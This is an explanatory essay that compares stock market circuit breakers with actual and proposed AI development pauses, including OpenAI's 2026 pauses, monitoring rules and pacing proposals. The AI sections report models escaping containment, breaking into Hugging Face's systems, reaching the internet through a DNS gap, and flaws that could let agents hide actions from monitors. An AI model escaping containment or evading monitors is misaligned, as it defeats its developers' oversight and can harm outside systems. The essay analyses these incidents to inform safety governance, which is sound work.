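The exchanges' global industry group published its own study of the four halts in May 2022. *Circuit breakers and market quality* used detailed trade and quote records to compare conditions before and after each halt. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, which the study cites as evidence against a magnet effect.

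The World Federation of Exchanges presented this as proof of good design in a press release titled *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The federation represents the businesses that write and run these rules, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It announced the direction of each change but not the size, so it is hard to judge how much the halts might have helped.

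The before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the one in the exchanges' 2021 review, because conditions would probably have improved anyway. The researchers also compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with similar companies just outside it and found no significant difference. This helps test whether index funds made things worse, but it can't show what the halts did because both groups of stocks stopped trading at the same time.

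The finding that traders held back has several possible explanations. On 9 March, anyone watching the S&P 500 fund could see that a halt was coming and may have decided to wait for the auction. This would have calmed the market if sellers were the ones waiting, but it would have removed buyers when they were most needed if buyers waited instead. Either way, the trigger would have changed behaviour before trading stopped, even without a rush to sell.

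The study's abstract reports that trading costs fell after the halts, but Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, quotes the research as saying that bid-ask spreads widened because liquidity providers faced more uncertainty. Both could be true if the researchers used different measures or time periods. The World Federation of Exchanges also reported that liquidity providers were more reluctant to trade after market-wide halts than after pauses in single stocks. This makes sense, since a dealer pricing one paused stock can check the share prices of competing companies, but a market-wide halt leaves no fresh stock prices to check.

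Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found similarly mixed effects. Volatility and quoted spreads rose immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped stabilise the market even though they made trading conditions worse at first.

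The extra buying is the best evidence from March 2020 for the return of buyers that Greenwald and Stein described. But some of it may have come from people who would have bought during those 15 minutes if the market had been open, so a rise in volume after a halt doesn't necessarily mean that the halt attracted new buyers.

Li and Yao used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. This is normally better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but a market-wide halt stops trading in every US stock, so a good comparison group is hard to find. Researchers can use other days, or compare stocks that they expect a halt to affect more or less strongly, but those days or stocks may differ for reasons unrelated to the halt.

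Price data also don't capture some possible benefits of halts, such as giving people time to check who can pay, which the Brady report wanted. Kodres argues that if investors begin to doubt that their trades will go through, the mistrust can become a bigger problem than the falling prices. This nearly happened in October 1987. In March 2020 the market's systems coped, so the halts had little chance to provide these benefits, and studies of that month can't show how useful halts would be in a worse crisis.

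### The day nobody can observe

To measure what a halt did, a researcher would need to see the same day without the halt, but measuring a magnet effect would require seeing the day without the rule. Days without a halt don't provide that second comparison, because the present rule applies on every trading day. On 11 March 2020, for example, there was no halt, but traders still knew that a 7 percent decline would trigger one, and that knowledge may have affected what they did.

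Evidence from more halts would help, but only up to a point. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, looked beyond the United States and studied nine halts in six countries. All nine took place in March 2020, in response to much the same news. Pauses in single securities are far more common, and Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 of them on two European trading venues. But investors who can't trade one stock can still sell another, or sell index futures, so they have less reason to rush to sell before a pause than investors facing a market-wide halt.

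The S&P 500 fell at least 7 percent on about a dozen days between 1962 and 2012, before the present trigger existed, so nobody on those days was selling to beat a halt at 7 percent. If volatility rose just as quickly when the index neared a 7 percent loss on those days, the trigger probably didn't cause the rise in 2020. Markets have changed since those earlier falls, and the crises had different causes, though computers already did much of the trading in 2008, when several of them occurred.

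The 3:25 p.m. cut-off could provide an even closer comparison, because it switches off Levels 1 and 2 while everything else about the day stays the same. Something like this happened on 16 March 2020, when the last slide towards 13 percent, after President Trump's remark about the virus, began just as Level 2 stopped applying. Fear of a Level 2 halt therefore can't explain the rest of that slide. If he had made the remark an hour earlier, the slide would have looked very much like a magnet effect, because prices would have been dropping quickly towards an active trigger.

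## AI pauses carried out and proposed by late 2026

Stock traders know before the market opens what will stop trading and for how long. AI developers have no such shared rule, though several people in the field now want one. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, twice paused part of its work on its own judgement. Proposals for more predictable pauses range from a single stop to a staged AI pause, in which restrictions on AI development tighten as AI systems cross successive thresholds.

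### Training, internal use and release

A developer can pause the training of a new model or further training that would make an existing one more capable. It can also stop its own staff from using a model or hold back the model's public release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into similar stages. According to a summary by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), models in research run in isolated computer environments. Once staff start using a model in their daily work, it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. A released model has far more users, some of whom want to use it to do harm. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety is insufficient.

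A pause that covered only the release of models would leave some of the danger in place. In early July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the usual tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. A review before each stage would not have been enough, because the evidence appeared only after people began using the model.

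### The case for agreeing in advance

The people who would have to order a pause have strong reasons not to. A company that stops loses time and money to its rivals, and in August 2026 both OpenAI and its closest competitor, Anthropic, were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that has already published what would make it stop will find it harder to explain away a warning sign.

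Agreement among several companies would also reduce what each one loses by stopping. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's version of this argument, which is that a lab can fall behind if it holds back alone, whereas under common rules each lab would know what its rivals had to do.

Calls for every lab to stop without such an agreement have a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no major lab did.

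### Rivals, delayed benefits and stalled safety work

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals won't stop. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An agreement among American companies doesn't answer this objection. But the objection is much stronger against a year-long pause than a two-week one, because a company with a lead of several months could pause for two weeks and still be ahead.

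A pause also delays any good the next models would do. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, lists faster scientific discovery, new medical treatments and better defence against cyberattacks among the benefits of AI. Cyber defence may be the most urgent of these. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI is giving defenders an advantage that may not last, since attackers will get the same abilities.

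How disruptive a pause would be depends on what it stops. When OpenAI paused training in September, ChatGPT and the company's paid service for software developers kept running as usual, according to the newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026). People could still use existing models and waited a little longer for new ones. Pausing the use of released models would be a much bigger step and would take tools away from defenders as well as attackers.

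A complete pause could also halt the work needed to end it, because researchers must run advanced models to find out whether they are safe. During its first pause, OpenAI addressed this by restarting safety research before other work.

### Summer 2026: two weeks without some training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach Critical. Critical is the highest level of danger in the company's safety rules.

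The incident had gone on for some time before OpenAI recognised it. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the models had written files to an internal service for software components to pass messages between agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that were supposed to have no contact. The models also reached the internet through this service. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

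OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

- Right after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research computers on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.
- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.
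- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date.
- Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Others already met the new standard and continued.

OpenAI made these decisions itself. According to Axios, Altman wrote at the time that the company had always said it would act if it "felt" that its models' abilities were outpacing safety work. That leaves the company to judge when to act, although a written threshold played a part in this case.

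OpenAI's post describes the two-week pause in the past tense but gives no start date. Condon places it in July, soon after the incident became public. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company had halted some internal activities. These accounts may refer to different parts of the same response.

The conditions for restarting were just as loose. During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring, but it published no standard that this work had to meet. It planned to delay the largest run until smaller ones had provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended, but didn't say how much more evidence it needed.

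OpenAI's more lasting change was a rule for pausing individual jobs. Automated detectors now monitor its most capable models during reinforcement learning and tests involving tools, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the job if they can't.

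This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it sets a deadline. It also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as the work being monitored.

### 20 September to 1 October: a wider pause

The rule soon faced a real test, and the response was too slow. On 20 September an agent was learning to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up website addresses, and sent questions through the gap to a public chatbot.

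OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. This delay was about five times the half hour staff have to rule out a false alarm.

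The agent doesn't seem to have done much harm, but it had reached the live internet. OpenAI's argument for the run's safety had relied on the model being unable to do so, the company wrote in an incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also stopped using them with tools for research.

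OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider pause may have been shorter, because it came some time after the company stopped the first run. The public learned of it on 25 September.

This time OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It blocked the route at two independent layers, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI did not resume the run that had caused the pause, but planned to start it over with more training to keep the model within its limits.

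These conditions were better than those of the summer because they followed from what had gone wrong. The first is fairly easy to judge, since a gap is either open or closed, but the second is harder because testers can always look for another flaw.

OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had met them. In October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting safeguards in use, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. The review suggests that outside reviewers could find problems OpenAI misses, but it took place before the pause, so it can't show that the restart came too soon.

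### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a faster way to stop a job. A central system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

The command acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains that the 35-second delay occurs because the computers keep a recent copy of the permission to run and don't constantly check for a new one. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay further. If Control Room breaks down, models lose their permission and stop.

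Control Room makes a pause easier to carry out, which addresses what went wrong in September, when OpenAI knew about the problem but its shutdown didn't work. It would not have shortened the 15 minutes before the alert, and it can't help if staff hesitate, because the 35 seconds begin only after they decide to pause. It also doesn't settle when a pause should happen.

### What Anthropic said in 2026

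On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. By that reasoning, a pause would be needed if the safeguards failed.

Some smaller stops followed. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and frozen the settings of some of its reinforcement learning. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had got out onto the internet. In August, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's 30-minute alerts, and in September, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool.

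On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He worried mainly that AI systems may soon be able to build better versions of themselves without human help.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its behaviour, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones.

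Everyone knows the waiting period's trigger and length beforehand, which was not true of either of OpenAI's pauses. It also applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so nobody has to admit to one in order to stop. But two weeks may be too short to find a fault that appears only after months of use.

### The two tiers of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI does have graduated thresholds. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model can reach one of two tiers, High or Critical. For cyberattacks, the two tiers work as follows.

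| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step | Sufficient safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never releases the model. Development must stop until they exist |

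The tiers therefore differ mainly in which stage they restrict. Without the right safeguards, OpenAI can't release a High model to the public but may continue developing it, and it must stop work on a Critical model at an earlier stage.

Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the highest tier. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and began monitoring every use of it with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. A Critical rating stops only work that lacks the required safeguards, and even in August some of Astra's training met the standard and continued.

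Models also moved quickly from one risk tier towards the next. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, and less than nine months later OpenAI had a model at the Critical tier.

The framework has two tests for whether self-improving AI has reached Critical. A model meets the first if it helps produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A developer would therefore see months of fast progress before the model met this test. The second test is the arrival of an AI researcher better than any human, which could come sooner.

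The framework lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and judge that doing so won't add much to the overall risk. This is understandable for a company acting alone, but it makes the thresholds less firm when competition is most intense.

In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, some of which depend on how much computing power a developer uses.

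OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. Training would stop unless the developer had made a case for continuing, whereas under a threshold rule it continues until something forces a stop. OpenAI admits that such arguments are not yet as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

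### Coordinated pausing and the compute pause button

Before any of these events, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, proposed a shared pause with a set trigger. In their paper *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the trigger is a failed test for dangerous abilities. The developer whose model fails pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. The pause has no fixed length. The developers study the dangerous ability, take precautions, and resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

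Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to set up a coordinated pause. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed the audit. Or a law could require them to test and pause. A law would deal best with a company that refuses to join, at least within one country.

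The labs adopted only part of the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds each set for itself. They did not promise to stop when a competitor's model proved dangerous. In the summer of 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra might be at OpenAI's highest risk tier, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own most capable models.

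Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law could obstruct a pause, because companies that agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. In September 2026, Altman backed a call by Amodei to slow down, and TechSpot reported that the two companies' shared position helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A legal requirement to pause would avoid most of this problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

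*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposed a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. Chips could carry tamper-proof limits on how many calculations they perform, or need a licence to keep working. Governments would trace chips from factory to user and control their production and export.

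This is much more a way of enforcing a pause than a rule for when to begin one. It could enforce a single stop or a series of tighter limits, depending on what governments agreed. It would also go furthest towards answering the objection about rivals, because a company can't easily train a large model without the chips. But it needs cooperation between countries that are competing over AI, and it would do less about dangerous models that already exist, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

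### Limits that rise in steps

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was itself asking for shared rules. In October it promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" that would combine joint action by the labs with government measures to monitor and encourage it. Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November offers a first version, which would limit how far AI can exceed human abilities and raise the limits as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

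The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Developers already calculate perplexity during training, which is an advantage, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned to break into computers, so they would have to rely heavily on the other tests. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

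In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The other plans leave this power to developers or to a future agreement. The bill would slow development instead of stopping it, so officials would need a way to measure the speed of progress as well as its level. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

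### Graduated measures and single stops

OpenAI's framework and its November proposal are the clearest graduated plans, and only the framework is in use. In both, a higher tier requires more safeguards rather than a longer stop, and work resumes when the safeguards are ready. Under the stock market rule, a higher tier can bring a longer stop.

OpenAI's two pauses were single stops. The summer pause ended at different times for different kinds of work, but the company had not laid out those steps beforehand. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the coordinated pause of 2023 are also single stops, though both can happen again with each new model. The compute pause button could work as a single stop or in steps, and the SAFE AI Act's power is closer to a speed limit than a stop.

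| Measure and status | Trigger | What it restricts | Tiers | Duration | Resumption | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026, carried out | Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical | Some reinforcement learning and other research jobs | Single stop | Two weeks for the main part, longer for some jobs | Better security and monitoring, with no published pass mark | OpenAI |
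| OpenAI's September pause, 2026, carried out | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and research use with tools of its most capable models | Single stop | Up to 11 days | Gap closed and further testing done, as judged by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in use but under revision | A model reaches High or Critical | Release at High, development as well at Critical | Two | Until safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | OpenAI |
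| Anthropic's waiting period, announced November 2026 | A new frontier model | Using it to improve future models | Single stop | 14 days | The period ends | Anthropic |
| Coordinated pausing, proposed 2023 | A model fails tests for dangerous abilities | Certain research and development | Single stop, repeated after each failure | No fixed length | Agreed safety thresholds reached | All participating developers |
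| Compute pause button, proposed 2025 | Left mainly to governments | Access to computing power for training | Depends on the limits chosen | Depends on the agreement | Restored access to computing power | Worldwide |
| OpenAI's shared limits, proposed November 2026 | A model reaches an agreed threshold | Building more capable models | Several, not yet set | Until safeguards are adequate | Developer shows that they are | All participating developers |
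| SAFE AI Act, draft | A government decision | How fast capabilities grow | Speed limit, not a full stop | While the limit applies | Not needed, since work continues under the limit | Developers under US law |

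## What the market rules suggest for a staged AI pause

Nobody has tried a market-style halt on AI development, so any lesson developers take from circuit breakers is an inference, however good the market evidence. Market history is more useful for working out the details of a staged AI pause, such as how far apart to set its tiers, than for deciding whether to have one.

### What to measure

US exchanges base their circuit breakers on the S&P 500 because it is broad and public, and a single stock can't move it far. No measure of AI progress comes close to matching it.

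Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is the most convenient trigger for a staged pause. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, much as traders learn the day's trigger values before the market opens. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a state agency must review that definition every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the review must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The drawback of compute is that it doesn't measure what a model can do.

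Perplexity is closer to ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure for all developers. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) on a text of *n* tokens is

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*) / *n*

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower *L*. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when *L* falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

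Scores from different companies can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.2 on an average word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses two, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, which puts them on opposite sides of a limit of 0.7. This seems fixable, for instance by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could put together such a text fairly easily.

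A harder problem to fix is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The flash crash had a milder version of this problem, when the Dow understated the collapse in individual stocks.

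Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but they can find only the dangers their designers thought of. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the compute pause button, prefer compute as the main trigger.

An incident, such as an agent escaping its controls, can also serve as a trigger. It corresponds to the direct signs of disorder that Hui Chen wanted market regulators to look for. An incident trigger doesn't go out of date as a number does, but it takes effect only after something has gone wrong. The market record supports using one simple public number, because traders need to know how close a halt is. No single number seems good enough for AI, so a workable rule would probably use compute to decide which training runs need checking, tests and perplexity to set the tier, and incidents to stop a run at once.

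### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

As the Dow rose, the fixed 250-point trigger fell from 12 percent of the index in 1988 to 4.1 percent by autumn 1996.

Legal compute thresholds have the same flaw. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is ten times as high. Neither law orders a pause, but a staged pause could set its tiers with the same kind of number.

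As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with only

10²⁶ / *gᵗ*

The table works this out for four published estimates of *g*.

| Estimated yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
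|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6.3 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The lowest figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compared the cost of running models at the same level of performance and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives 6.3 as a best guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the gain at several times a year, possibly ten or more. The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability, so it is a better measure of how quickly others can catch up than of how fast the leaders advance.

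Even at the lowest rate of improvement in training efficiency, a fixed compute threshold goes as far out of date in one year as the 250-point trigger did in eight. Within about two years, a model trained with the amount of compute in the EU's threshold could match one that previously needed the higher amount in California's.

The true rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar estimates, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. But Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. There may not even be a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years (2.7 times a year) with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small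 models (1.35 times a year). It also attributes most of the gain to one change in how developers build language models. A law that lowered its threshold by a fixed factor every year would therefore be too strict in some years and too loose in others.

Most of these estimates also predate the faster progress of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold gain each year would become ninefold. This is a guess, because capability can also rise for other reasons.

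A rising Dow made halts too easy to trigger, while better algorithms have the opposite effect, letting capable models stay under the threshold. This has already begun. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

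McCandlish added that the Hugging Face incident had fallen outside regulation because of reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers.

Growing budgets also make a fixed compute threshold drift, as the market's fixed point triggers did in the 1990s. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that more models could cross the threshold as computing technology improves and investment continues. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, the rate assumed in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 18 months. A fixed threshold can also cover an inefficient model while missing a more capable one that used less compute.

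Planned reviews failed to keep the market's first triggers up to date. California's department must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, however, the European Commission can update the EU threshold without full approval from Parliament.

Percentage triggers with automatic resets solved the problem for markets. The closest AI equivalent is another idea from Al Ramiah and colleagues, who suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations scored 150 on a broad set of tests, and a later one matched that score with 3 × 10²⁵, the threshold would drop to 3 × 10²⁵. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) already identifies models that match earlier ones with less compute. To set a legal threshold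 this way, regulators would need reliable compute figures, which most developers keep secret.

### When the baseline moves too often

Automatic resets have a weakness too, since the S&P 500 can lose 6 percent a day for seven days without a halt.

Suppose an AI rule requires a pause if a new model scores more than 10 points higher than the one before it. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would trigger a pause if the developer made it in one release. Six releases, each less than 4 points better than the last, could produce the same gain without triggering a pause. The developer might not be trying to avoid the rule, since frequent small releases are normal in software.

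A compute trigger that resets its baseline each year has the same problem. If the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, a trigger set at ten times the previous year's largest run would never take effect, even though runs would be 91 times as large after three years.

A better baseline would be the last model to pass a full safety review. In the example with six releases, the third model would trigger a pause because it would be 11 points above that baseline. The rule could also keep a limit on the gain from one release to the next, to catch sudden jumps. Markets have no threshold for losses over several days, so we can't judge from their record how well a cumulative threshold works. But the case for one seems stronger in AI, where abilities gained in small steps remain.

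### How far apart to set the tiers

The Chinese and South Korean records suggest that the gap between tiers should be much larger than a market's normal daily move. Chen likewise told Vereckey that a more volatile market needs wider limits.

For AI, the gap between tiers should be large enough for developers to finish their safety work before reaching the next tier. If the measure moves at rate *r* and the work takes time *T*, the gap should be at least *r* × *T*.

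The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen at very different rates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. It would take 11 months to fall through Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later one. At the later rate, if developers needed six months to build better monitoring, the tiers would have to be about 0.08 apart. These times are rough. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tested its models on little text and mentions a concern that the sharp acceleration is partly a measurement artefact.

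Models also improve in larger jumps than an index usually makes. The S&P 500 generally falls 7 percent before it falls 13, but a new model could pass two tiers in a single training run. Developers would have to measure progress during training, because testing only finished models would reveal such a jump too late.

### How long to stop and how to restart

The market evidence favours short halts with a known end, at least for the lower tiers, because the prospect of a long closure gives people a reason to rush to trade before it begins. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones follows the same logic.

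A market halt can have a fixed length because what buyers need is time. An AI pause usually starts because of a fault, and a 14-day pause may end before anyone finds it. But if the pause is open-ended, developers will press for an easy restart condition, and opponents of AI can always ask for one more test. A reasonable compromise would combine a fixed minimum length, a published condition for restarting, and a date by which an outside body must rule on whether the developer has met the condition.

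The reopening auction tests the market before normal trading resumes. A developer could similarly restart small runs first and go on to large ones only if the small ones went well. When an auction fails, Nasdaq widens the range of acceptable prices and tries again, so the stock eventually reopens. Copying that step would be dangerous, because a safety review that lowered its standard after every failure would eventually approve anything.

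Developers may also advance faster after a pause than they did before it. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", meaning progress in algorithms that builds up during a limit and comes into use all at once when the limit lifts. Similarly, S&P 500 futures dropped in March 2020 as soon as their overnight price floor lifted.

If developers stop training for six months but their methods keep getting 6.3 times as efficient each year, the first training run afterwards gets about 2.5 times as much out of the same compute. At 3 times a year, it gets 1.7 times as much. Larsen and colleagues still think a delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They also note that lifting a limit gradually reduces the problem, which supports raising limits in steps.

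### Covering every venue and practising the stop

When one market stops and a related one stays open, trading moves to the open one. AI developers could likewise move from restricted work to unrestricted work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that perplexity is useful in research but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica summarizes these concerns by saying that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would give them time to find better training methods. A pause should therefore cover pretraining, reinforcement learning and the use of new models in AI research.

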